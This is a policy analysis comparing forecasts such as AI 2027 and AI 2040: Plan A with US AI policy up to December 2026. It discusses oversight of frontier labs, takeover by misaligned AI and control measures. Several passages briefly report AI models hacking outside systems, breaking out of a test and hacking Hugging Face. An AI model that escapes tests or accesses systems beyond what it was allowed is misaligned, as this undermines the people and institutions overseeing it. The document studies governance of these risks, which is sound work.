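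Eleven AI bills passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena (2026), *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Members of both parties urged House leaders to act immediately, and Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender (2026), *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributes the lack of consensus partly to the President's opposition to regulation.

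On September 30, Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, told the Senate Subcommittee on Disaster Management, District of Columbia, and Census that there was about a 50% chance that AI companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028. His testimony came a year before Congress sends its subpoenas in *AI 2027*, but the subcommittee has little power over the labs.

### The three proposals of December 2026

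As of December 4, three major proposals to regulate frontier AI were before Congress, according to *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so their sponsors have given up what the White House and the industry most wanted from a federal law.

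| Proposal | What sets it apart |
|---|---|
| Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside AI companies, makes developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways, and lets the government limit how fast capabilities grow |

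The SAFE AI Act would do the most to address the danger in *AI 2027*. OpenBrain keeps Agent-2 for its own research, so a rule that applies only before release would not cover it, but an official inside the company could see it. Permanent inspectors are also the strongest form of oversight on Cheng and Katzke's list of levers. However, most of the Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it became law. Even if it became law in January 2027, they would begin in July 2028, three months after superintelligence arrives in the slowdown ending.

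### The midterm elections

Democrats won the midterm elections on November 3, 2026. Reuters reported that investors feared the result would slow data center construction. Voters also opposed data centers in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in 10 states.

The election will probably affect investigations before it affects legislation. The party that controls a chamber chairs its committees, so Democratic chairs can demand documents and testimony that the administration would rather keep private. *AI 2027* does not mention the midterms, but in its scenario the opposition party leads the calls to stop AI in October 2027. With that party in charge, committees could issue subpoenas well before then.

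New laws remain hard to pass, since the President can veto them. Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will also expire and have to be reintroduced. The forecasters were therefore right to expect few federal laws on frontier AI, but they underestimated how much Congress would do short of passing one.

### State laws

The forecasts' larger omission is the states. *AI 2027* mentions state laws only in a footnote, as something the White House could override to help OpenBrain. This was understandable in April 2025, because California's governor had vetoed the most ambitious state AI safety bill six months earlier. But he signed a milder one, SB 53, in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act that December. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus in such state bills that developers should write and publish safety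 frameworks. The draft Great American AI Act included this requirement, with the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's law.

SB 53 would apply to OpenBrain, whose employees work in San Francisco. It requires large developers to send regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally to the state's emergency office. State officials could therefore learn, about nine months before the public hears of any danger, that Agent-2 might be able to escape. The law also protects employees who report such dangers to the state attorney general or federal authorities, which gives a worried researcher an alternative to leaking a memo to a newspaper.

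These rules would probably not stop OpenBrain. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and the company is worth $1 trillion. Once its work is classified, it could also refuse to share the details with state officials. But the state would have its own source of information about the company, unless Congress blocked the law.

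## Federal AI policy from 2023 to 2026 compared with the forecasts

Congress passed little AI legislation from 2023 to 2026, so Presidents Biden and Trump made most federal AI policy through orders, memoranda and agreements with companies. A new president can cancel most of these in a day. Aschenbrenner wrote while Biden was president, and the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* about ten weeks after Trump returned to office, so neither had much evidence of how the second Trump administration would treat AI.

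### Biden's order and its repeal

The White House began by getting promises from seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which agreed in July 2023 to test their models before release and to protect unreleased model weights. Eight more companies joined in September, including Nvidia and Palantir, according to a White House fact sheet copied on the Longterm Wiki.

President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 legally required developers to report to the Commerce Department on any model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it never issued a final version.

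Critics such as Mehra thought the Defense Production Act did not authorize the reporting duty. But the Act lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can support national defense. The government could argue that it needs to know what AI companies' models can do to judge what those companies might contribute.

In October 2024 Biden also signed a national security memorandum on AI, ordering agencies to give developers timely information about foreign hackers and spies. In *AI 2027*, the theft that leads the White House to send its own people into OpenBrain happens more than two years later.

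President Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed a new order that made "America's global AI dominance" the goal and called for an action plan within 180 days. In February Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety".

In the main forecasts, the federal government's knowledge of AI and its power over the labs grow at varying speeds but almost never shrink. The repeal shows that the government can lose a source of information because of an election.

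### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Government testing survived the change of president better than the reporting rule did. The Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, in November 2023. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the institute early access to their models. In his memorandum, Biden then made it the industry's main contact for voluntary testing and asked it to test at least two frontier models before release.

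In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI's new instructions emphasized "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, and added the task of assessing foreign models. CAISI kept working with the labs, and in 2025 its testers found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

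The administration published *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025, with more than 90 recommendations. Most concern faster innovation, data centers and exports, but a few resemble measures in the forecasts. The Action Plan recommends that CAISI evaluate frontier models for national security risks, and that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others help developers guard against hackers and disloyal employees. It also recommends that the Pentagon sign agreements in advance with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. Such agreements would be much easier to defend in court than the plan in *AI 2027* to take data centers from OpenBrain's rivals, although they would give the computing power to the military rather than a favored lab.

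In December 2025 Trump signed an order against state AI laws. He told the Attorney General to create a task force to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from some states. The White House's March 2026 recommendations to Congress continued this policy and, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), avoided new regulatory bodies. The administration used federal power to reduce regulation of the labs when, in Cheng and Katzke's account, federal control over them would be growing.

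### Export controls

Export policy changed direction more than once. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips that fell just under the limits. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued a worldwide rule that sorted countries into three groups. The rule also required a license to export the weights of the most capable closed models, the first American control aimed at weights.

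The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply. Its policy on chip sales to China changed repeatedly that year. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and in July it reversed that decision. In August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from such sales. By December the President was willing to allow sales of the much more powerful H200 in exchange for 25% of the revenue.

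*AI 2027* depends on a chip shortage in China, which holds DeepCent back even after the theft. If American chip sales reduce that shortage, a theft would be more dangerous and officials would have more reason to fear China than they do in the story. The sales also suggest that the real President saw the chips partly as a source of revenue and a bargaining tool, which the fictional President never does.

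The strictest use of export law in 2026 was the June directive that made Anthropic shut off two of its models for 18 days. None of the main forecasts predicted that the government would use this law to restrict an American lab's customers before using it to tighten the limits on China's chips.

### Pentagon contracts

The forecasters correctly predicted the form of the Pentagon's AI contracting but got the date wrong. The Pentagon gave OpenAI a $200 million contract in June 2025, and in July it announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google and xAI. OpenAI's was an other transaction agreement for prototypes, as the AI Futures Project had guessed. Nothing public suggests that it had the DX priority rating that OpenBrain's contract has in the scenario.

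The contracts came about a year and a half before the ones in the original text of *AI 2027*, and they went to four companies instead of one.

### The accord of September 2026

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had made promises to Biden in 2023, did not sign. Dario Amodei signed for Anthropic four days after a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply chain risk.

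The accord asks each company for four layers of control, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from all of the others

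The first layer is broader than the June order, which mainly concerned hacking. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes the accord as promising that models will not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". By then Meta had joined OpenAI and Anthropic in disclosing such incidents. The controls also apply during training, so they could cover a model like Agent-2 that a company never releases.

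The fourth layer resembles the Oversight Committee in that both are small groups that receive the evidence on whether a model is safe. Under the accord, however, each company has its own committee, and no government official sits on it. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which the officials on the fictional committee failed to do. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, who would lose money if the company paused its most valuable model.

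The accord has no legal force, though the signatories acknowledged that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". Amodei called it only "a start". David Sacks treated it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

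The same day, the New York Times published a story close to the leak in *AI 2027*. It reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to Basu. The story came too late to have prompted the accord. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force five days later, but its stated purpose was to keep America in the lead, and there is no good evidence that the story caused it. In the forecast, officials join the company's management within weeks of a similar story.

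### The task force and its deadlines

ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026) reports that the force, chaired by Clayton, answers to Trump and Chief of Staff Susie Wiles. The other members named in the report are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the government's personnel office, and Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic. None of them is from CAISI, the office with the most experience testing models.

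The accord set no deadlines. On December 3 the task force met the six companies and agreed on some, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By December 31, 2026 each company should have an internal safety team, an outside auditor and a public timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls in place. The companies will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post.

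Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, so a company could meet all of its own deadlines before anyone outside it had completed an assessment. Still, Biden's 2023 promises had no such deadlines, and the new ones let outsiders tell by February whether the companies are keeping their word.

### What the President said about risk

Trump's public statements about AI's risks varied during these months. On September 14, according to the Associated Press, he called fears that AI could destroy humanity a "hoax". Two weeks later he hosted executives, some of whom had expressed such fears themselves. In early November, Reuters reported that he didn't "mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust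 regulation".

Trump became more willing to admit that AI was dangerous, but he still preferred to have companies police themselves. He is so far a counterexample to the common assumption among forecasters that officials who accept the danger will seek stronger powers.

### Forecast and fact side by side

In the table, "early" means that a measure came before its predicted date, and "late" means that the date passed without it. "Absent" means that the measure has not happened but its predicted date has not passed yet, and "reversed" means that policy moved in the opposite direction.

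| Measure | Forecast | Record by December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracting | The Pentagon hires the leading lab in late 2026 (*AI 2027*) | Four labs under contract by July 2025 | Early |
| Clearances | Everyone who works on the leading lab's models, by July 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Only for classified work | Absent |
| Government testing | Officials rely on OpenBrain's assurances in late 2025 and see Agent-2 in early 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Voluntary tests since 2024 | Early |
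| Export controls | Tighter chip controls in August 2027 (*AI 2027*) | Tighter until January 2025, mostly looser since | Reversed |
| Merger of labs | Late 2026 to 2028 (*Situational Awareness*); November 2027 (one ending of *AI 2027*) | None | Absent |
| Government project | By 2027 or 2028 (*Situational Awareness*) | Only the Genesis Mission, which applies AI to science | Absent |
| Voluntary commitments | Labs join a national project more or less "voluntarily" (*Situational Awareness*) | Safety promises in 2023 and 2026 from companies that remain rivals | Early, but much weaker |

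No measure is late, because nearly all of the forecasts' deadlines fall in 2027 or 2028. The measures the government adopted earlier than forecast are ones a company can accept without losing control of its research. The government may be holding off on the heavier measures until AI is more capable, as the forecasters would argue, or it may not want them. The record up to December 2026 fits both explanations.

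The entry on testing is the least certain because much of the recent evidence is secret. Trump's June order called for a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models, and on September 9, 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups asked him to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process that gives the government priority access. Outsiders can't tell from the letter how thoroughly the agencies test a model or what they do if they dislike the results.

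### Two calendars

A forecast can be wrong about the date of a government action because AI progresses faster or slower than expected, even if it is right about how officials respond to each new capability. Separating errors about AI progress from errors about the government's response requires an estimate of how fast AI has progressed compared with the scenario.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each of the scenario's numerical predictions a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 that it moved half as fast. The overall pace for 2025 was about 0.65. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year instead of $18 billion. The best score on a test of programming skill was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the forecast of 85%.

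The 65% figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, so the team sensibly averaged by category to keep them from dominating. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The difference shifts the timing of some events by almost a year.

In the scenario, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027, 22 months after the scenario's publication in April 2025. At 65% of the expected pace, those 22 months become about 34 (22 ÷ 0.65), which moves the theft to February 2028. The same calculation gives new dates for the government's later steps.

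| Event in *AI 2027* | Original date | At 65% | At 84% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of Agent-2 | February 2027 | February 2028 | June 2027 |
| Security clearances | May 2027 | June 2028 | October 2027 |
| Contingency plans | August 2027 | November 2028 | January 2028 |
| Oversight Committee | October 2027 | February 2029 | April 2028 |

If AI progressed at 65% of the scenario's pace, the White House would draw up its contingency plans in the month of the next presidential election, and a new President would create the Oversight Committee a few weeks after taking office. Elections, budgets and the expiry of the Defense Production Act would still happen on their original dates. Slower technical progress therefore changes the scenario's politics, including who is in office, so its events can't all just be moved back by a year.

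The calculation also changes the comparison in the table of forecast and fact. December 2026 was 20 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that corresponds to about 13 months in the story, or May 2026, when OpenBrain has done little more than reassure officials about Agent-1. Measured by AI progress, Washington would be well ahead of the fictional government, and the criticism that the AI Futures Project made the state too slow would be stronger than when events are compared by date.

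But the 65% figure describes only 2025. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI would code autonomously. By April, his team thought better programming tools pointed to a pace closer to the original scenario. His September testimony to the Senate still implied a later date than the one in *AI 2027*.

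Other evidence from 2026 points to faster progress. In November, the evaluation group METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the prediction error of the company's base models had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. This does not mean that progress toward the events in the scenario was seven times faster. Valuations, which lagged behind the scenario in 2025, have partly caught up. The AI Futures Project forecast that the leading company would be worth $2.5 trillion by the end of 2026, and Basu reports that Anthropic's leaked prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion.

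If progress ran at 65% of the scenario's pace until the end of 2025, it would have to run about 25% faster than the scenario from January 2026 to reach the February 2027 level on time, which is not an enormous acceleration. Progress in 2026 can't be properly graded until the year is over, so mid-2027 to early 2028 is a reasonable guess for when Washington will face a model like Agent-2, though the original date is still possible.

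In its grading, the AI Futures Project estimated that the leading American company had a lead of zero to two months at the end of 2025, compared with three to nine months for OpenBrain in the scenario. A government with several nearly equal suppliers depends less on any one of them. The team did not grade the government's behavior in 2025. It commented on the passage in which OpenBrain reassures officials about Agent-1, but only to discuss what real models could do.

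### Forecasts that officials read

The forecasters were also trying to influence the people whose decisions they predicted. Axios' *First look* (2026) names Vice President Vance as a reader of *AI 2027*. Vance himself mentioned in a May 2025 interview with the columnist Ross Douthat that he had read the paper by Douthat's guest, Kokotajlo. Douthat had interviewed Kokotajlo about the forecast that same month in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025).

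Douthat asked Vance whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too. Pessimists can fairly complain that he took the scenario as a warning about losing a race, even though both of its endings show how dangerous the race is. But he did not reject a pause, which is more than most senior officials had conceded by then.

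Few if any federal decisions appear to have changed because of the forecast. In the seven months after the interview, the administration published a plan titled "Winning the Race", loosened restrictions on chip exports and took action against state AI laws. The accord of September 2026 followed a series of real security incidents, which are enough to explain it without any influence from forecasts.

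A forecast's warning can also lose force if events seem to lag behind the forecast. In August 2025 Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said "the Doomer narratives were wrong", partly because the leading models performed so similarly. The AI Futures Project later confirmed the similarity in its grading. But that similarity alone was little reason to dismiss the danger, because several labs can automate their research at about the same time.

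These effects make the forecasts harder to score. If officials act earlier than *AI 2027* predicted, the scenario may have misjudged them or may have helped prompt them to act. The early Pentagon contracts are clearly a forecasting error, because the Pentagon was already arranging them when the scenario was only weeks old. Measures from 2027 onward will be harder to judge, because by then forecasters will have testified to Congress and at least one of their readers will have spent two years in the White House.

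## AI 2040: Plan A and the objection that the government is not one actor

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, its next big scenario after *AI 2027*, on July 9, 2026. The group wrote it openly for the people in Washington whose behavior it had tried to predict in *AI 2027*, and calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen led the work, and Kokotajlo was one of five co-authors.

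In the scenario, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. According to Astral Codex Ten, several "Mythos moments" convince the government that it has no control over events while the race continues. But analysts keep insisting that China will gain a dangerous advantage if the United States slows down alone. By 2028, the data centers under construction cost twice the US military budget, and AI is the biggest issue in the presidential election (Hamamoto, 2026, *What Is AI 2040?*). In 2029, the unnamed winner declares that "this mad race toward superintelligence must end" and offers China a deal that delays superintelligence until 2040.

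In "AI 2040: Plan A", China accepts the deal because it has similar fears about social unrest and rogue AI. It is also losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. Neither country trusts the other, so the deal lets each check what the other is doing.

The authors also sketch what happens if the President chooses differently. Five of them estimated how likely each course is.

| Plan | What Washington does | Authors' odds |
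|---|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to slow down | 3–15% |
| B | Merges the major labs into one project under the President and sabotages China's AI program | 8–15% |
| C+ | Slows American labs through domestic regulation | 8–25% |
| C | Leaves it to the leading lab to spend some of its lead on safety | 10–20% |
| D | Lets the labs race at nearly full speed | 25–50% |
| S | Agrees with other countries to halt frontier development indefinitely | No separate estimate |

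Presidential hopefuls were not yet competing over such plans in August 2026. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) found that only two potential candidates, the Democrats Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna, had expressed any support for a pause on data centers. A progressive pollster worried that Vice President Vance might take up the issue first. An essay from the Council on Foreign Relations predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue of the 2028 election, but acknowledges that AI policy did not appear in Gallup's latest poll of voters' main concerns. The votes against data centers in November 2026 make the prediction more believable, though people who oppose a new data center in their area may not want Chinese inspectors in existing ones.

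### What the government has to do

Plan A requires the US government to take these steps, in roughly this order:

| Year | Act |
|---|---|
| 2027 | Congress passes a transparency law, which changes little |
| 2029 | The President proposes the deal to China |
| 2029 | Officials make large owners and suppliers of AI chips declare their major purchases and sales |
| 2029 | The United States admits Chinese inspectors and sends its own to China |
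| 2029 | Officials stop all new training runs and put monitoring devices in data centers |
| 2029 | Officials offer cash and amnesty to people who reveal untracked chips |
| 2030 | Training resumes, and companies must publish almost all of their AI research |
| 2032–33 | The government charges for permits to use computing power and robots, and pays the proceeds to citizens |
| By 2034 | American companies build new data centers in Mongolia, and Chinese companies build theirs in Canada |
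| 2035 | Regulators stop AI from advancing beyond the level of top human experts |
| 2040 | Regulators relax the limits, and people hand AIs powers that they can no longer take back |

The declarations start with companies that have bought chips worth about $100 million or more. By the end of 2029, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of AI computing power.

The American data centers in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada are a safeguard against a renewed race. If the deal collapsed, China could easily seize the American ones, and the United States could seize the Chinese ones. The owners would destroy their chips first, so nobody could use the computing power built during the deal to race even faster.

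When Alexander summarized the plan, the payments to citizens started at $25,000 a year in 2033. They now start at $45,000 a year in 2032.

Under Plan A, each country regulates its own companies, as 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains, and there is no global regulator. American agencies would therefore have to do most of the regulating in the United States.

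### Friedman's objection

Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticizes *AI 2040: Plan A* for treating the United States as a "unitary executive machine". Private companies own the labs and data centers. Congress passes laws and controls spending, courts decide property and constitutional claims, agencies have overlapping powers, and states influence energy and construction. A President who wins an election by campaigning on AI still has to deal with all of them.

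In 2029, AI labs and federal agencies would have many reasons to object to the deal with China. A lab could sue to protect its trade secrets. The Commerce Department and the Energy Department could both claim the job of running the inspections, and counterintelligence officers would probably regard some of the Chinese inspectors as spies. One successful lawsuit could delay the deal, because China has little reason to stop training while an American company continues.

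Friedman also argues that fear does not make a government good at everything. The United States has strong courts, private experts and capital markets, but it is less able to direct companies and build infrastructure quickly. China can do both, but is poorly suited to independent audits and honest disclosure of military work. In Plan A, each country suddenly acquires the other's strengths. Outside evaluators can tell an agency what a model does, but they cannot give the agency the authority to issue an order or the staff to hear appeals.

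Some of what Plan A requires has happened before on a smaller scale. Under a 1987 treaty on nuclear missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors monitored a private company's rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah, for 13 years. But negotiations had begun in 1981, the Senate approved the treaty, and the Pentagon set up a new agency for inspections. The plant's owner was a defense contractor that depended on the government. Friedman notes that Plan A allows about three years to go from immature prototypes of monitoring equipment to worldwide enforcement.

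Plans B and C, by the same authors, provide some of the best evidence for the objection. In Plan C, the United States refuses to let Chinese inspectors into its data centers, and the talks fail. In Plan B, such inspections are a "nonstarter". The officials who refuse in those plans presumably also work for the President in Plan A, where they put up no serious resistance.

A reader of Astral Codex Ten asks which President could make such a deal, and compares it to Nixon's opening to China, which only a trusted anticommunist could have managed. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks decision procedures, so officials would know what every lab was doing but have no agreed way to decide what to allow.

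The labs might resist less than Friedman expects. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government to support an international effort to pace the automation of AI research. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that OpenAI and Anthropic had basically endorsed the request. But a company that supports a slower pace could still fight an order to publish its most valuable secrets.

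### Why not just take over the companies?

A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement made nearly the opposite objection. Friedman thinks the President in Plan A does more than a real one could, while the commenter thinks a frightened government would go further. The commenter argues that if candidates compete to offer the boldest response to an unpopular industry, one of them will promise to take it over, which is simpler to explain than inspections and permits. They also doubt that officials who believed in dangerous superintelligence would leave it under private control.

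AI 2040: Plan A does consider a government takeover of the labs, contrary to the reader's claim. Plan B puts the labs' staff, computing power and algorithms under the President, but it combines this takeover with sabotage of China. The paper does not explain why a President who wanted a deal with China would not also take over the labs, which could make it easier to guarantee that the labs complied with the deal.

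The early history of nuclear power supports the reader's view. In 1946 Congress made the government the owner of all material that could fuel a bomb, and did not allow private ownership until 1964. However, no large private industry was selling that material to the public in 1946. Participants in the IAPS workshop also thought nationalization was one of the least likely forms of a government-led project.

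Kokotajlo treats a takeover of the labs as a danger. He told Lawfare that if all the frontier companies were in one country, its government could nationalize them and leave one man in control of all the AIs. Plan A therefore spreads AI across several countries and makes its training public. These measures could protect the rest of the world by the mid-2030s, but they would not stop an American President from taking over the labs in 2029.

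### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040: Plan A* defends its use of a story with "scenario scrutiny", the idea that many policy proposals stop looking workable when someone tries to write a detailed, plausible account of how they would succeed. An author who has to say what happens each year will notice gaps that are easy to miss in a list of principles.

Kokotajlo would like policymakers to go further and hold war games in which someone tries to break the plan. In his Lawfare interview, he gives the example of Japanese officers who rehearsed the Battle of Midway in 1942. The player commanding the American side ambushed the Japanese fleet, but the officers dismissed the result because they assumed the Americans did not know the fleet was coming. In the actual battle, the Americans did know, and they defeated the Japanese.

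Scenario scrutiny has so far tested the American half of Plan A much less than the Chinese half. Astral Codex Ten says that the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Plan A works out in detail why China would agree, how it might cheat and how inspectors could catch it, but opponents in the scenario's Washington put up much less resistance. A war game with players representing an unwilling lab, a hostile Senate and a federal judge would answer Friedman better than further work on monitoring devices.

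Richard Ngo, who helped improve the plan, made a related criticism of its "selective optimism". According to the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Ngo found it hard to tell which events the authors recommended and which they included for realism. Larsen replied by pointing to a supplement that separates the two.

"AI 2040: Plan A" claims only that its plan is "plausible enough to aim for". Friedman cites its estimate of a roughly 48% chance that the deal would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. Combined with its authors' 3–15% odds of Plan A happening at all, that implies about a 2–8% chance that the deal happens and holds for a decade. By August, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, Kokotajlo had raised his own odds for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered those for Plan D from 30% to 20%.

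A plan with such low odds can still be worth recommending if the alternatives are bad enough. Eli Lifland, a co-author, estimated a 72% chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI if the government attempts Plan A, compared with 25% under Plan D. These are rough guesses, but they are why AI 2040 does not treat "Washington would never do it" as a decisive objection. Friedman can answer that an attempt that failed halfway might be worse than a smaller deal that lasted.

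The authors have since moved closer to Friedman's position. Friedman would begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and domestic laws that could survive a change of President. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he might regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. Hamamoto lists four options that the team proposed in August:

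- a temporary pause on improving frontier models
- minimum shares of computing power for outside customers (perhaps 70%) and transparent safety work (perhaps 25%)
- a limit on the models that labs may use to automate research, such as only those at least nine months old
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce

The United States could adopt any of these measures without China's consent or Chinese inspectors. Each would still need a legal basis and an agency to enforce it, but officials could start with one and learn from it.

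### Allison's three models of government action

Political scientists have argued for decades about whether to treat a government as a single actor. Graham Allison's 1969 article "Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis" and his 1971 book *Essence of Decision* set out three ways to explain what a government does. He applied each to the crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and responded with a naval blockade.

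The rational actor model treats a government as one person who compares the options and picks the one that best serves their goals. On this view, the United States chose a blockade in the Cuban missile crisis because it was firmer than a protest, was less dangerous than an air strike, and left the Soviet leader room to retreat.

The organizational model treats a government as a group of large organizations that mostly follow established routines. Leaders can choose only from what these organizations already know how to do, and the best guide to what an organization will do tomorrow is what it is doing today. Officials decided on October 4 to send a spy plane over western Cuba, but it did not fly until October 14, partly because the CIA and the Air Force disagreed about whose pilot should fly it. The Soviets built their secret missile sites in the same pattern they used at home and did not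 camouflage them. This would have been foolish if the government had acted as one person, but under the organizational model, the construction crews were following their usual procedures.

The bargaining model treats a decision as the result of a contest among officials with different jobs, interests and access to the President. In the Cuban missile crisis, Robert Kennedy and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara favored a blockade, while the military chiefs wanted an attack. Under this model, the outcome depends on who is in the room and whom the President trusts, and it can be a compromise that nobody wanted at first.

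### The February 2027 decision under each model

The President's decision in *AI 2027* not to nationalize OpenBrain is a good test of the models. All of them can explain the decision, but each implies that something different would have changed it.

| Model | Why OpenBrain stays private | What could change the decision | What to expect after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational actor | A takeover might slow the company that is keeping the country ahead of China | New facts, such as a smaller lead | The President reconsiders nationalization |
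| Organizational routine | No agency knows how to run an AI lab, but the Pentagon knows how to amend a contract | An agency that already has a takeover plan | Agencies do what they normally do, such as guarding secrets and hacking rivals |
| Bargaining | The President trusts advisers from the tech industry | Different advisers | Officials who wanted a takeover try again, and some go to Congress or the press |

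A forecaster who uses the rational actor model should watch the gap between American and Chinese AI. One who uses the organizational model should care more about whether the Energy Department or the Pentagon has a written plan for running a lab. Under the bargaining model, one adviser's resignation could matter more than the gap or the plan.

The AI Futures Project shows some bargaining in February, when the tech advisers win the argument over nationalization. After the theft, the organizational model fits better, because the government responds by providing security staff and launching cyberattacks, both of which its agencies already know how to do.

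The rational actor model fits the aftermath of the theft less well. OpenBrain's failure to protect the country's most important technology is a strong new argument for a takeover, but the scenario does not show the President reopening the question. The officials who lost the argument in February also stay quiet. In the real White House of 2026, by contrast, supporters of the canceled AI order revived it within two weeks.

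Almost any outcome fits the bargaining model once reporters have found out who argued for what, so the model is useful for prediction only if the forecaster says in advance which officials matter and what they want.

### Too slow, too unified or too abrupt?

Critics of these forecasts mainly object that the government in them acts too slowly, behaves too much like one person, and becomes decisive too suddenly.

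| Forecast | Too slow? | Too unified? | Too abrupt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Situational Awareness* | Somewhat, at first | Yes | Yes |
| *Soft Nationalization* | No | Yes | Mostly not |
| Centre for Future Generations | Varies by scenario | Mostly | In Arms race |
| *AI 2027* | Somewhat, before 2027 | Partly | In the forced sale of November 2027 |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | Yes, until 2029 | Yes, from 2029 | Yes, in 2029 |

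The criticism that Plan A makes the government act too slowly is fair for small measures but unproven for large ones. By the time Plan A came out, the government had hired four labs, tested their models and made Anthropic shut off two of its models. In the scenario, the government does little more than that over the next two and a half years, despite repeated alarms. A possible reply is that none of the real measures slowed the race, which is what Plan A means by an important change.

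The strongest objection is that the forecasts treat the government as one actor, although this applies less to *AI 2027* than to the others. In *AI 2027*, officials disagree about nationalization and about how dangerous a rogue AI would be, and the Oversight Committee splits 6–4. In Plan A, candidates argue over several policies, and in Plan C the companies resist a slowdown. *Situational Awareness* has the least internal conflict. Cheng and Katzke name many policy levers but say little about which agencies would fight over them.

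In nearly all of these forecasts, officials argue before a decision and then carry it out. In 2026, many of the arguments continued after the decision. Agencies kept negotiating with Anthropic after the President banned it, and two courts reached different conclusions about the punishment.

Whether the government moves too abruptly in Plan A depends on what it is trying to do. thezvi defends the plan by pointing to Covid, when policies that had seemed impossible became law within weeks. But most of what the government does in the scenario in 2029 is technical work, and during Covid it handled technical work much worse than spending. A President could announce the deal overnight, but building the inspection system would probably take years.

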